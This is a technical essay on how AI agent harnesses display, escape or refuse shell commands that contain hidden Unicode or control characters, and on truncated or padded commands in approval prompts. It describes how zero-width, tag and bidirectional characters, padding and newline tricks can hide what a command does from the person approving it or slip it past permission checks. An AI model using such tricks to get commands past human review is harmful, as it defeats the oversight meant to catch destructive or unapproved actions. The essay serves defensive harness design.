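The larger objection is that the harness now runs a different command from the one the model wrote. Often the change is harmless, as when a stray carriage return disappears from the end of `echo done`, but it can also break the command. If the model writes the comment `# list the files` on one line and `ls` on the next, removing the newline produces `# list the filesls`. Bash treats all of it as a comment and does nothing. Since an empty result is normal for many commands, the model may continue as if the folder were empty.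 A command that writes instructions for the build program Make would lose the tabs that Make requires.

Changing a command can also make it act on the wrong file. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, so a folder might contain two files whose names differ only by that character. If the harness deletes the character from a `cat` command, the command prints the other file. A command that deletes files could permanently remove the wrong one, and the person would have no warning because the name on the screen would match the file that was deleted. Control characters cause the same problem less often. Linux allows them in file names, so a harness that always stripped them could not name such a file directly.

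These costs are hard to justify when a harness that finds a suspicious character can instead show it as a code or refuse the command. Refusal also stops the command from running, but the model can then write a clean version, which the person sees before it runs. If a harness does strip the executed copy, it should do so before both the permission check and the display, so that the check does not approve a different string from the one that runs. It should also tell the person and the model that the text has changed.

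## Showing hidden characters as visible codes

A harness can escape hidden characters, which means displaying a short visible code in place of each one instead of deleting it from the display. Deno switched to escaping in 2024, after deleting characters had concealed part of a file path from its users. If `cat notes.txt` contains a zero-width space before the dot, an escaped display reads `cat notes\u{200B}.txt`, and the shell still receives the zero-width space. How well this works depends on what the codes look like and which characters the harness replaces.

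### The escaping algorithm

1. Take the exact string that the shell will receive if the person approves, including anything the harness itself adds to the model's command. Store it and don't change it again.
2. Make a second copy for display, and go through it one code point at a time.
3. Decide by a fixed rule whether to flag each code point.
4. Replace each flagged code point with a visible code that contains its number. Leave the others as they are.
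5. Add the harness's own colours and borders, then draw the result.
6. If the person approves, run the stored string.

The last step matters because a harness might instead recover the command by decoding the displayed copy, and any decoding mistake would change what runs.

The second step is easy to get wrong in JavaScript, because its strings store every code point above U+FFFF as two halves, and neither half counts as a format character. Looping over whole code points instead of halves catches U+E0061, one of the invisible "tag" characters that Rashidi used to hide text from approval views.

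OpenClaw began escaping shell commands this way in March 2026, with change 43687, *Security: escape invisible exec approval format chars*. Unicode assigns every code point a general category, such as Cc for control characters or Cf for format characters. OpenClaw's one-line filter replaces each Cf character with `\u{`, its hexadecimal number, and `}`.

One test for the change uses the command `bash safe.sh` with a zero-width space before the dot. It checks that the approval request contains `bash safe\u{200B}.sh` and that the plan for running the command still contains the original character. A second test checks the text OpenClaw sends when it forwards a request to a chat app, where the person answers by typing.

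The change puts the escaped text in the approval request's `command` field, which creates a small risk that a developer will later mistake it for the string to run. A name such as `displayCommand` would make this mistake less likely.

### Notations for hidden characters

Programmers have many ways to write the same hidden character. *ANSI Escape Sequences*, ConnerWill's cheatsheet for terminal programmers, lists `^[`, `\033`, `\u001b` and `\x1B` for ESC. OpenClaw uses `\x1b` in the tool titles it builds for other programs and `\u{...}` in its prompts for shell commands. The choice of notation affects which characters a harness can show and whether the person can mistake a code for ordinary text.

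| Notation | ESC | Zero-width space | Where it appears | Ordinary text that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in braces | `\u{1B}` | `\u{200B}` | OpenClaw's command prompts | the same characters, typed |
| Control picture | `␛` | none | Crush | the symbol `␛` itself |
| JSON code | `\u001b` | `\u200b` | Claude Code's JSON output | none |
| Caret | `^[` | none | many terminals and shells | the same characters, typed |

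The braces in the first notation mark where the code ends. In `\u{200B}5`, for example, the 5 clearly belongs to the command.

Control pictures are Unicode symbols that represent control characters, each fitting an abbreviation such as "ESC" into the space of one character. Crush, a terminal coding agent from the company Charm, uses them in Bagabas's change *fix(tui): escape control characters in tool call content*. Unicode lists the pictures in the same order as the C0 control characters, so the program finds the right picture by adding hexadecimal 2400 to the character's number. ESC (U+001B), for example, becomes U+241B. This addition doesn't work for DEL, which has a separate picture.

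A control picture takes up only one column, so it keeps text aligned, but its tiny letters are hard to read at normal size. Unicode also has no pictures for the C1 group, zero-width characters or bidirectional controls, and Bagabas's code passes all of these through unchanged. When it draws code, it also turns each tab into four spaces, so tabs and four spaces look identical. The change affects how Crush draws the content of tool calls in the conversation, but not the approval dialog, where the same code would need to filter more characters.

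Crush has another version of this feature, which Hoxha merged in *Merge pull request #176 from charmbracelet/escape-sequences*. It splits the text into pieces and measures how many columns each one takes up. It copies pieces that have any width and writes those with none as codes in faint type. The whole sequence for red text, for example, appears as a faint `\x1b[31m`, so the reader can see which printable characters belonged to it.

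Selecting characters by width requires no list of categories, but the result depends on how the program measures text. For example, a zero-width joiner after a letter normally counts as part of that letter. The two together have width, so Hoxha's version would probably copy the joiner unchanged. The tests cover ESC, the null character and DEL, but no invisible characters.

Claude Code can also report its work as JSON for other programs to read. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), this output has represented DEL, the C1 group and all format characters as `\uXXXX` codes since 26 October 2026. JSON already required codes for the C0 group, so people can now print the raw output in a terminal without triggering escape sequences. A character above U+FFFF takes two codes, so the tag character U+E0061 appears as `\udb40\udc61`, which few readers would recognise.

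Anthropic notes that parsed values are unchanged, so a program that reads the JSON gets the original characters back, including any zero-width spaces. An editor extension that builds its own approval prompt from this output therefore has to escape the command again before displaying it.

Bash has its own notation for hidden characters. It reads `$'notes\u200b.txt'` as a file name that contains a zero-width space, so a person could copy a command displayed this way and run it. The notation suits a harness that holds a command as a list of arguments, because it can quote each one separately. It is harder to use when the command is a single string, because bash does not recognise the notation inside double quotes. The harness would have to work out where each quotation begins and ends, exactly as bash does.

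### Commands that already contain a code

The March version of OpenClaw's filter doesn't change backslashes, so two different commands can look identical on screen. If the model writes `echo \u{200B}` using eight ordinary characters after the space, the filter finds no format character and displays the command as it is. If the model replaces those eight characters with a real zero-width space, the filter still displays `echo \u{200B}`. Bash prints `u{200B}` for the first command and an invisible character for the second.

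Agents can have legitimate reasons to type such text. JavaScript uses the same notation inside strings, so an agent fixing a bug with invisible characters might well put `\u{200B}` in a test. The person would then see what looks like a warning, even though the command contains nothing hidden. After seeing several such tests, they may make the more serious mistake of assuming that a real zero-width space is just typed text.

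JSON avoids the problem by doubling every backslash in a string. The typed text becomes `\\u200b`, while the character becomes `\u200b`. But shell commands often contain backslashes, and doubling them makes the commands harder to read. A person who knows bash would read `ls my\ file` as listing one file with a space in its name, but would read the doubled version, `ls my\\ file`, as listing two files.

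A narrower rule is enough. The harness can flag a backslash only when `u{` comes directly after it, and replace it with its own code, `\u{5C}`. The typed text then appears as `\u{5C}u{200B}`, and `ls my\ file` stays as it is. Different commands always get different escaped texts under this rule:

1. In the escaped text, `\u{` occurs only where the harness has written a code. The harness has replaced the backslash of every typed `\u{`. Joining a code to its neighbours cannot create another one, because every code starts with its own backslash and ends with a closing brace.
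2. A program can therefore read the escaped text from left to right, turn each code back into its character, copy everything else, and arrive at the original command.
3. If two commands had the same escaped text, this program would have to produce both from it. It produces only one, so the commands must be the same.

Developers can use the same decoding program to test the filter on generated commands. The argument covers the text that the harness draws, but not how similar two letters look in a given font or how the screen wraps a line.

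An unambiguous filter has to run exactly once. OpenClaw escapes a command when it records the approval request and again when it prepares the text for display. Its second pass changes nothing, because `\u{200B}` contains no format character. With the backslash rule, a second pass would change `\u{200B}` to `\u{5C}u{200B}`, and the person would mistake the hidden character for typed text.

Any escaping filter that changes nothing on a second pass has the same flaw as stripping, because it makes a command and its filtered version look the same. A notation without this flaw will therefore change some commands again if they are escaped twice. The safest place to escape is the last step before drawing, with every earlier part of the harness handling the original string.

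Styling can also separate codes from typed text. Deno shows codes in white on red, and Emacs, a text editor, can put them in boxes. GNU's *Glyphless Character Display* describes boxes that contain either a hexadecimal number or an acronym of the character's name. An acronym such as "ZWSP" may be easier to understand than a number. A command cannot imitate the colour or the box as long as the harness also escapes the control characters that could produce them.

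But styles can be lost before the text reaches the person. OpenClaw forwards approval requests to chat apps as plain messages, and other harnesses keep logs or send notifications to phones. So the backslash rule should provide the distinction, with the style making it easier to notice.

A later version of OpenClaw's filter also masks access keys in the displayed command so that they do not end up in a chat history. The filter finds keys by their pattern, which a zero-width space in the middle of a key breaks. Replacing the space with a visible code would also break the pattern. OpenClaw therefore searches both the original text and a copy without invisible characters, masks whatever either search finds, and still shows newlines as visible codes. Commands that differ only in their keys can then look the same, but the mask shows that something has been hidden.

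### Which characters to replace

Six characters are enough to show how common filters differ. Four are familiar: ESC, the C1 character U+009B, the zero-width space and the right-to-left override. The other two are the Hangul filler (U+3164), which stands in for a missing part of a Korean syllable, and the blank braille pattern (U+2800), a braille cell with no raised dots.

The table also uses the Unicode property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which marks characters that software should draw as nothing if it has no special support for them. "Yes" in the last four columns means the filter replaces the character with a code.

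| Character | Category | Default ignorable | C0 and DEL only | Cc and Cf | Cc, Cf and default ignorable | Everything except printable ASCII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U+001B, ESC | Cc, control | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| U+009B, C1 introducer | Cc, control | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| U+200B, zero-width space | Cf, format | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| U+202E, right-to-left override | Cf, format | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
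| U+3164, Hangul filler | Lo, letter | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| U+2800, blank braille pattern | So, symbol | no | no | no | no | yes |
| **Characters caught** | | | **1** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

Bagabas's change to Crush has the narrowest filter, covering only C0 and DEL. It lets through C1 characters, which still affect current software. BASHing data 2 (2025), a blog about working with data in the shell, printed every C0 and C1 character between `AB` and `CD` in the Linux terminal sakura. The single character introducer (U+009A) made the next character disappear from the screen, although a text editor showed that it was still in the text. In such a terminal, `echo hello` with U+009A before the `h` would look like `echo ello`.

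BASHing data 2 reports the same behaviour in a second terminal, but it also reports a different result from 2018 and has no explanation for the change. A harness therefore can't safely decide which control characters are harmless by testing them in one terminal, and it is simpler to flag all 65.

Filtering by the categories Cc and Cf does this and also catches the format characters, including all twelve bidirectional controls. Claude Code's JSON output covers both categories. The original OpenClaw filter covered only Cf and would have caught just two of the six, the zero-width space and the override. OpenClaw has since added newlines, carriage returns, two Unicode line separators and the Hangul fillers.

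A character's Unicode category does not always match what a reader sees. The Hangul filler (U+3164) counts as a letter, so a filter for control and format characters lets it through. If it replaces the space in `echo hi`, bash looks for a single program whose name contains the filler. On screen, the command may look normal or lack a space, depending on the software. Bertholet (2024) reported that `wcwidth`, which many Linux programs use to find how many columns a character occupies, wrongly gave the filler some width when Unicode's rules called for none.

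The Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property solves this case. The Unicode Consortium publishes it in the data file DerivedCoreProperties.txt, so developers don't have to compile their own list. Servo's *default_ignorable_code_point*, the documentation for a Rust function, states that the Consortium will place future characters of this kind within the same ranges, so a filter based on the property can catch some characters that do not exist yet. Python's standard library does not directly support the property, according to UnicodeFYI, but the add-on package `regex` does.

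Even with this property, the filter misses the blank braille pattern (U+2800). Unicode classes it as an ordinary symbol because an empty cell is a legitimate part of braille text, and no Unicode property identifies characters that look blank. The filter also misses the no-break space (U+00A0) and the line separator (U+2028), because both have separator categories. A harness can catch all three by flagging every separator except the ordinary space and adding U+2800 by hand.

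WebKit's developers faced the same question when a user asked them to show hidden characters in the page inspector of WebKit, Safari's browser engine. One developer asked in the bug report whether to escape the whole "C" group of Unicode categories. Besides control and format characters, that group contains unassigned code points and private-use characters, whose appearance depends entirely on the font. Flagging these in an approval prompt makes sense because few commands need them. Escaping the whole group would still reveal only four of the six test characters.

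The strictest filter leaves only the 95 printable ASCII characters unchanged: unaccented letters, digits, common punctuation and the space. It catches all six and also distinguishes visible text that looks the same but uses different code points, which no list of invisible characters can do. For example, Unicode can represent `é` as one code point or as `e` followed by a combining accent, so a folder on Linux can contain two different files whose names both look like `café.txt`. The strict filter shows them as `caf\u{E9}.txt` and `cafe\u{301}.txt`. It also exposes a Cyrillic letter in an English word.

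This strict view fills the display with numeric codes for anyone who doesn't work in English. Each letter of a Persian file name becomes about seven characters, so an eight-letter name takes up about 56 columns and even its owner cannot read it. A better default is to flag only control, format and default-ignorable characters, unusual separators, private-use and unassigned code points, and the blank braille pattern. People who want to check a name could switch to the strict view with one keypress.

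Newlines and tabs are control characters too, so a filter for Cc would turn both into codes. OpenClaw now writes a newline as `\u{A}`, so `echo one` and `echo two` appear on one row as `echo one\u{A}echo two`. The person can tell there are two commands, but a 40-line script becomes one dense block. Showing a small marker and then starting a new row keeps the newline visible and preserves the layout.

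### Bidirectional text

A bidirectional control can reorder whole arguments as well as the letters of a word. Take a command that stores `echo`, a space, a right-to-left override and then `1 2 3`. An editor panel that follows the display rules draws

`echo 3 2 1`

while bash passes the three words to `echo` in their stored order. Hive Security uses the common name for attacks that disguise program code with such controls, Trojan Source, which has the vulnerability number CVE-2021-42574.

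After escaping, the panel shows this line as `echo \u{202E}1 2 3`. The numbers appear in the order that bash receives them because the displayed copy no longer contains the override. A terminal that ignores the display rules would show the numbers in that order even without escaping, so there the code only reveals that the command contains an override.

Hebrew and Arabic letters can change the order in which text is displayed without any control characters, so replacing those characters with visible codes is not always enough. Suppose the stored command is `cp ABC DEF`, where the capitals stand for Hebrew letters. It copies the file ABC to DEF. The display rules treat the two names and the space between them as one run of right-to-left text, so the panel shows `cp FED CBA`. Someone reading the arguments from left to right would think that the command copies DEF to ABC.

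Showing every Hebrew letter as a code would restore the order but make the names unreadable. The harness could instead escape any overrides in the command, then add its own to make the displayed copy run from left to right. The names would then appear in the right order, as `cp ABC DEF`, but each Hebrew name would be spelled backwards.

Isolating each unbroken run of right-to-left letters gives a better result. Unicode has controls that make software arrange a piece of text separately from its surroundings, and the HTML element `bdi` does the same on web pages. With each run isolated, the panel draws `cp CBA FED`. The arguments stay in the order bash uses, and each name reads correctly from right to left. The harness needs no shell parser, because it isolates only the letters. A name with a hyphen, such as `ABC-DEF`, still looks odd because its two halves appear in left-to-right order.

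Not all terminals follow these instructions. In October 2026, Anthropic added a direction setting for text drawn by Claude Code's plug-ins and described its effect only for Windows and VS Code's terminal. Developers of a harness that works in many terminals have to find out which ones reorder text, or make the harness reorder it.

### Persian, emoji and false alarms

Visible codes draw attention, and for some users most of them would be false alarms. A Persian file name may contain a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), for example between the word for "book" and its plural ending. The name would then appear with `\u{200C}` in the middle.

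The code also changes the order in which the letters appear. Let capitals stand for Persian letters, with a non-joiner between `ABC` and `DEF`. Without escaping, a panel draws `FEDCBA`, which a Persian reader reads correctly from the right. With the code, it draws `CBA\u{200C}FED`, because the Latin letters in the code split the word in two. A reader who starts from the right then reads the second half first. The harness can prevent this by isolating the whole name as right-to-left text. It must then also isolate the code, or the display rules may move the backslash to the other end of the code.

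A setting could exempt non-joiners between Persian letters, but the exemption isn't always safe. A non-joiner stops two letters from connecting, and the reader can usually see the gap. But some letters, such as alef, never connect to the next letter, so a non-joiner after one changes nothing on screen, and two file names that differ only there would look the same. The harness should exempt the character only where the letters would otherwise connect, and only if the panel or terminal draws connected letters.

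Emoji cause more false alarms because agents often put them in commit messages. The colour version of the warning sign is the sign followed by an invisible variation selector (U+FE0F), which has the default-ignorable property. A family emoji contains several people linked by zero-width joiners. The Scottish flag is a black flag followed by six tag characters, which take up 54 columns when escaped.

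The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of valid emoji sequences, so a harness could leave the hidden characters in those sequences alone and flag them everywhere else. This would remove most of the unneeded codes, but some different strings could then look the same. A terminal that cannot draw a family emoji as one picture may draw its members side by side, whether or not the text contains joiners, and many fonts draw the warning sign identically with or without its selector. These differences rarely matter in a commit message but can matter in a file name, so escaping everything is the safer default. Anyone who finds the codes distracting can turn on the exemption.

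### Codex and Copilot in VS Code

Codex's source code includes a stored picture of its approval prompt, which its developers use to test for unintended changes. The picture in *fix: truncate long approval prefixes when rendering* shows a three-line command that runs a short Python script. Codex starts a new row at each newline and adds no visible code or marker. This is easy to read, but newlines are the only hidden characters in the command, so the picture doesn't show how Codex handles a zero-width space.

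Codex also has a function called `escape_command`, but it adds the quotation marks that a shell needs around arguments with spaces and doesn't turn hidden characters into visible codes. When the command is a script for `bash -lc`, Codex's usual way of starting bash, a related function returns the script unchanged, though a later stage could still filter it. Approvals for tools from outside servers use a different view, which shows a name, a description and a list of inputs. *The Invisible Payload* (2026) warns that mainstream terminals and editors draw nothing for tag characters in such text.

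Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises people to check a tool's actual inputs as well as the agent's explanation, and to compare details such as commands, paths and web addresses with the task. People can follow this advice fully only if the approval view reveals hidden characters in those inputs.

A control character can end up in a command even when no attacker put it there. The bug report *Copilot sends literal ^U character to Terminal* describes how GitHub's Copilot often put the character U+0015 in front of a command in VS Code's terminal, which made the command fail. Many Linux shells clear the line when they receive this character, but the reporter's shell treated it as text and displayed it in caret notation, as `^U`. Another user solved the problem by changing the settings of PSReadLine, the part of PowerShell that handles typing.

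The report describes the terminal after the command was sent, so it doesn't establish what Copilot's approval view displayed. If a harness adds such a character after preparing the view, even a perfect escaping filter will miss it. The harness should add the character first and then escape the complete string.

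## Refusing commands that contain hidden characters

A harness can also refuse a command that contains a hidden character. It doesn't run the command or ask the person to approve it, but sends the model a message identifying the character and its position so the model can rewrite the command. If the space in `ls *.py` is a no-break space, the message might read: "Not run. Character 3 is U+00A0, a no-break space. Use an ordinary space, or write `$'\u00a0'` if you need this one." The model probably meant an ordinary space, so its next attempt will be easy for the person to read.

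A harness can escape a hidden character so that the command looks different from any other, or it can refuse the command and never display it for approval. If the harness refuses every command that contains a zero-width space, a `\u{200B}` in the prompt is always text typed literally in the command. This only works for the characters on the harness's refusal list, so it should still escape any other hidden characters.

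On the card about refusals (P8), Joshi warns that a message that says only "denied" invites retries and workarounds. The message should say who or what refused (a person, a rule, a safety check) and that the action did not happen. For hard rules, Joshi would also have it forbid workarounds. A hidden-character refusal should instead invite the model to try a different spelling. It should also show the character as a code, because the model might copy a raw one into its next attempt.

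Joshi does not settle whether models retry refused actions with a different spelling, or how many refusals should end a turn. A model that keeps copying the same file name from a listing could be refused many times, so the harness needs some limit on refusals.

### Claude Code's changes of October 2026

Claude Code has refused to run commands that contain hidden characters in skills and custom commands. Skills are folders of instructions that the model loads when needed, and custom commands are an older format for the same purpose. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that a skill can contain a shell command after an exclamation mark, such as `git diff HEAD`. Claude Code normally runs the command and puts its output into the skill's text before passing the text to the model.

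According to Anthropic's release notes, since 5 October 2026 Claude Code has refused to run a command in a skill if it contains raw control characters other than tab and newline. The refusal message shows where the characters are. The model did not write the command and can't correct it in time, so somebody has to edit the skill. The edit is usually quick because Claude Code picks up changes to a skill's text during the session. Refusal makes sense because people often get skills from a shared repository and may never open the file.

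The change covers commands embedded in skills and custom commands, not the commands the model writes as it works. The release note mentions only control characters, so a zero-width space would apparently pass.

A second change, on 14 October, covers names. Claude Code no longer offers a skill or custom command whose file or folder name contains an angle bracket or any hidden, direction-changing or blank-like characters until somebody renames it. It also ignores a `name` setting with such characters. People start a skill by typing its name, for example `/deploy`, so two names that look the same could start different skills.

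Refusing a name that contains hidden characters causes little inconvenience because changing the name once fixes the problem permanently. Google's guidance for identifiers goes further and recommends only unaccented letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, which prevents conflicts between two encodings of the same accented letter. Claude Code, however, accepts other alphabets. When it compares the name of a skill from the user's online account with that of a local one, it ignores invisible characters but treats look-alike letters as different. The user then has to tell the two skills apart by a label showing where the online one came from.

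Claude Code also refuses some commands that the model writes, though for a different reason. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the desktop app and VS Code used to ask before running a dangerous `rm` or `rmdir` command, which deletes files or folders. Since 22 October, they have immediately denied the command and given a hint for rewriting it, so that unattended sessions can continue. The same reasoning applies to hidden characters, because a warning in a prompt doesn't help if nobody is there to read it.

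### The Google Workspace CLI's check

A program that an agent calls can refuse hidden characters too. The Google Workspace CLI, `gws`, gives people and agents command-line access to Gmail, Drive and other Google services. Poehnelt explains in *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents* that he built it to reject control characters because agents generate invisible characters. He gives no figures for how often this happens, but his advice to treat the agent as an untrusted caller doesn't depend on the rate.

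One of the original checks looked at single bytes and rejected those below 32, along with DEL (127). In *fix(validate): reject dangerous Unicode characters in input validation* (March 2026), abhiram304 pointed out that this let through every zero-width character and bidirectional control, because UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, represents each of them as several bytes, all above 127. The change adds 15 characters to the refused list: three zero-width characters, the byte order mark (U+FEFF), nine bidirectional controls and two line separators. Google released it in version 0.17.0 (Google Workspace, *googleworkspace/cli v0.17.0*).

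*fallow-cli 2.91.0*, the source code of another command-line tool, contains the same mistake. According to a comment, its check stops agents from accidentally passing invisible characters, but the check rejects only bytes below 32, except tab and newline, so a zero-width space passes.

The check in `gws` runs after the shell has read the command, while a harness checks the command before the shell reads it. If the model writes a zero-width space as the visible escape code `$'\u200b'`, bash turns it into the real character before `gws` starts, so `gws` refuses it. A harness can accept the escape code and refuse only the raw, invisible character.

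A ban has a bigger drawback. The list of banned characters in `gws` includes the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, so an agent cannot save files to a folder whose Persian name contains a non-joiner. Japanese names still pass in abhiram304's tests, but ordinary Japanese doesn't need these characters.

### Why commands seldom need raw control characters

A program that prints red text has to produce an ESC character, but the command that starts it does not have to contain one. Every character in `printf '\033[31m'` is visible, and `printf` turns `\033` into ESC when it runs. This suggests a general argument for refusal:

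1. For almost every command with a raw control character, another command does the same thing with a visible code.
2. A person can read the code but cannot see the raw character.
3. The rewrite costs the model one more attempt.
4. So the harness loses little by refusing the raw version.

The rewritten command may still be unsafe. Its `printf` still sends an escape sequence to the terminal, so the harness has to filter the output as well. An attacker who has influenced the model can also get it to write the same bytes as visible codes. Refusal only ensures that the reviewer can see them.

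The claim that a visible version almost always exists carries most of the weight, so it is worth testing on awkward cases.

**File names.** Suppose a folder already contains `notes.txt` with a zero-width space before the dot. The model can name the file exactly with `cat $'notes\u200b.txt'`. Older versions of bash, including the 3.2 that Apple has long shipped with macOS, do not support `\u` and need the character's three bytes, as in `$'notes\xe2\x80\x8b.txt'`. A good refusal message gives the form that works in the current shell. Otherwise the model may try a wildcard such as `notes?.txt`, which also matches `notes1.txt`. This is mostly harmless with `cat`, but a command that deletes files could remove the wrong one.

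The model also has to identify the hidden character in the file name, which an ordinary listing may not show. The Python command `python3 -c 'import os; print(ascii(os.listdir()))'` lists the file names with every non-ASCII character printed as a code. Existing files with hidden characters in their names are therefore inconvenient to work with, but the model can still use them when commands containing those characters are refused.

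**Test fixtures.** A program that detects hidden characters needs test files that contain some. In Firefox's test code on Searchfox, the right-to-left override appears as the visible escape sequence `\u{202E}`, and the test writes the real character to a temporary file when it runs. It then checks that the detector reports exactly one problem, on line 1. An agent could create the same test without any hidden characters in its command.

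The argument is weaker for scripts that need joiners. A Persian commit message may contain a zero-width non-joiner in every second or third word. The model could write each one as `\u200c`, but the message would be harder to read than the original, which defeats the purpose of the rewrite. The Unicode Consortium notes that Arabic, Hebrew and other right-to-left scripts use bidirectional controls too.

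A harness should not refuse every invisible character. Good candidates for refusal are control characters other than tab and newline, as well as unusual spaces and the two bidirectional overrides, which commands rarely need. The harness should show joiners as escapes instead, with any exemptions that readers of scripts that use them may want.

### Commands and file contents

Refusal suits commands better than files, mainly because an agent can write almost any character in the shell as a visible escape sequence. Most programming languages also allow this, but plain text does not. If a Persian README contained `\u200c` in place of a non-joiner, readers would see the code itself. Files also often contain text that the agent didn't write, such as a translation with thousands of joiners, and refusing to save it would stop useful work.

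A narrower rule can work for program code. Kitware's *reject_bidi.rs* check rejects commits that add text lines containing any of nine bidirectional controls, but it allows joiners. GitHub, which hosts all kinds of text, began warning about hidden Unicode characters in May 2025, according to a reader's comment under the blog post *detecting malicious unicode* (2025).

The two cases overlap when a command contains a whole file. Agents often write files with a "here-document", a block of text inside the command that bash passes to a program such as `cat`. If the model puts the end marker in quotation marks, bash copies the block literally, so a code such as `\u200c` would appear in the file as six visible characters. In this case the refusal message should direct the model to the harness's file-editing tool, where the person can review the text as an edit.

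### Asking with a warning

The harness can open the approval prompt instead of refusing the command. It shows the hidden character as a code, adds a warning and lets the person decide. This suits characters with legitimate uses, such as a joiner in a file name, because the model doesn't have to rewrite anything and the person may know that the name is right.

The warning should appear before any text the model writes about the command. Joshi recommends putting the harness's own reason for the warning in a separate labelled row at the top, since the model can write a calm description of a dangerous command. Joshi would also remove one-tap approval for flagged requests and let users deny them, but not approve them, from notifications on a locked phone.

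Ona, a coding-agent product, checks the instructions people give the agent, not the agent's commands. It automatically replaces look-alike letters with Latin ones, strips bidirectional controls and shows a banner with the number of characters it found. Correcting a command this way could make it act on a different file, but Ona's rule for detecting look-alikes would be useful in an approval prompt. The rule flags a letter only if the word mixes scripts, so it flags a Cyrillic letter in an English word but not a fully Cyrillic word.

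People pay less attention to warnings they see too often. Many developers already approve some commands without close review, and Joshi suspects, from a single observation, that approval requests for harmless actions push people towards more permissive modes. It therefore seems best for the harness to refuse the first attempt when the model is likely to rewrite the command without the hidden character. If the model sends the same character again, the harness should show the user a warning and ask for approval, which also prevents an endless loop of refusals. When no user is present, it should refuse the second attempt as well.

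### Testing that no variant runs unasked

Most harnesses let some commands run without asking, so hidden characters matter even when no prompt appears. Joshi's card on reading shell commands (P2) describes a test for this. The developer takes every command form allowed to run without a prompt and inserts each control character and each space-like character at every boundary between its parts. The developer then runs all the variants through the permission check in every mode, and none may run without a prompt.

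The command `git status`, which only reports the state of a project, has three boundaries: before `git`, between the words and after `status`. Placing one of the 65 control characters, or one of the 18 separators besides the ordinary space, at one of these boundaries gives 83 × 3 = 249 variants. A list of 100 similar commands would give about 25,000, which a computer can check quickly.

The test can catch a newline placed between `git` and `status`, which makes bash run `git` by itself and then look for a program named `status`. A checker written in Python might split the text with the standard `split()` function, which treats a newline, a no-break space and several control characters as ordinary gaps between words. The checker would then read `git status` and allow both lines, although nobody had approved a program named `status`. Joshi describes a similar fault in general terms. Developers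 had written code to find a command's name and later relied on it to approve whole commands.

If, before checking permissions, the harness refuses commands containing unusual spaces or any control character except tab and newline, 243 of the 249 variants never reach the checker. The other six contain a tab or a newline, so the checker must still handle them correctly. Developers should also run the test with refusal switched off, because refusal could hide a fault in the checker. The test would be stricter if it also inserted characters inside words and included zero-width characters.

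Joshi marks the P2 rule as "Open" because Crewroom does not yet meet it. The self-assessment gives no further details, so the failure may involve hidden characters or one of the card's other difficult cases, such as a command name stored in a variable.

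## Long, padded and cut-off commands

A command made only of ordinary letters can still be partly out of sight when the person approves it, because a harness has limited room to draw it. Agents often write long commands, and a single one may contain a 200-line script or the whole text of a file. Part of such a command can go unseen in four ways:

- *A fixed limit.* The harness draws the first 240 characters, say, and drops the rest, however large the screen is.
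- *A small box or terminal.* The harness draws everything, but the text runs past the edge and the person can't reach it.
- *Padding.* A long run of spaces, tabs or empty lines fills the visible area, and whatever comes after it lands outside.
- *Collapsed lines.* The harness folds the command into one line or a heading, and the person has to click to open it.

A fixed limit is the worst of these because scrolling can't reveal the missing text. Collapsing is the mildest because the person can open a folded command before answering, so the command can still count as faithfully displayed if the fold is marked. Padding does harm mostly when combined with one of the others. If the person can reach the whole command, 300 spaces in the middle only make them scroll further, though they may stop too early because the command seems to have ended.

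Cutting off the end of a command is risky because it can hide what the command changes. If `sort names.txt > sorted.txt` is cut after 14 characters, the user sees only `sort names.txt`, which would just print the names in order. The hidden part makes the shell write them to `sorted.txt` instead, replacing any existing file with that name.

### How much fits on a screen

A traditional 80-column by 24-row terminal has room for 1,920 characters. If the harness's border and margins take four columns and its question and answers take eight rows, the command gets 76 × 16 = 1,216 characters. A 240-character preview fills just over three of those 16 rows, so a harness that cuts there wastes most of the space available for the command, even in a small terminal.

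These figures assume that each character takes up one column, which is often wrong:

| 240 of these characters | Rows on an 80-column screen |
|---|---|
| Unaccented letters | 3 |
| Chinese characters, two columns each | 6 |
| Tabs, if the harness draws each as eight spaces | 24 |
| Newlines | 240 |
| Zero-width spaces, drawn as they are | 0 |
| Zero-width spaces, each shown as `\u{200B}` | 24 |

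A character limit doesn't reliably control how much of a command the person can see. A script of 17 very short lines might have fewer than 200 characters and still overflow a 16-row box, while a 240-character preview could consist entirely of zero-width spaces and look empty. To find out whether a command fits, the harness has to first replace hidden characters with codes, then break the result into rows at the current width and count them.

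### Faults and fixes since 2025

SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* reports that Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, had a display fault involving long runs of whitespace, which Google fixed in version 0.1.14 on 25 July 2025.

A month later, users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained about plain truncation. According to the forum post *Chat Sidebar- Agent suggest command*, the chat panel used to wrap long commands over several lines, but version 1.5.1 cut them to one. The poster wanted to check the web address and parameters of a request, which didn't fit on one line.

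Cursor later began collapsing commands in the panel. In the 2026 thread *Commands being executed are being hidden by default*, one person replied that clicking a command should open it. A user who approves commands manually asked for a setting to collapse only the commands they had already approved. That seems right, because people most need to see a command before deciding whether to approve it. These are individual reports about particular versions, so Cursor may behave differently now.

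Codex has had several faults of this kind. *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex source with its change notes, describes a September 2025 redesign that showed the pending command in the conversation history but not in the dialog, which showed only an optional reason. The history has more room than a dialog, but the person has to look away from the question to see what they are approving. After the person answered, Codex added a dimmed record of the command, cut to 80 characters with an ellipsis. Cutting the record does little harm as long as the full command is still in the history above it.

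In January 2026 a Codex developer found an approval prompt that showed no command. The change *Chore* explains how to reproduce the empty dialog in the VS Code extension or the desktop app by adding a rule that requires approval for `echo` and then asking Codex to run `echo "approval-test"`. The request sent to the editor had no field for the command, although its `reason` field quoted one. The fix added the command, the folder it would run in and a parsed list of its actions.

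Another Codex fault hid part of a command for reasons unrelated to its length. *Approval only showing start of command*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the fault in Codex on a MacBook, where it was set to ask before leaving its sandbox. The requests looked oddly simple, so the poster had Codex ask to run a test command that activated a Python environment and then, after `&&`, printed a sentence with `echo`. The dialog showed only the part before `&&`, but both parts ran. Opening the command's entry afterwards didn't reveal the second part either.

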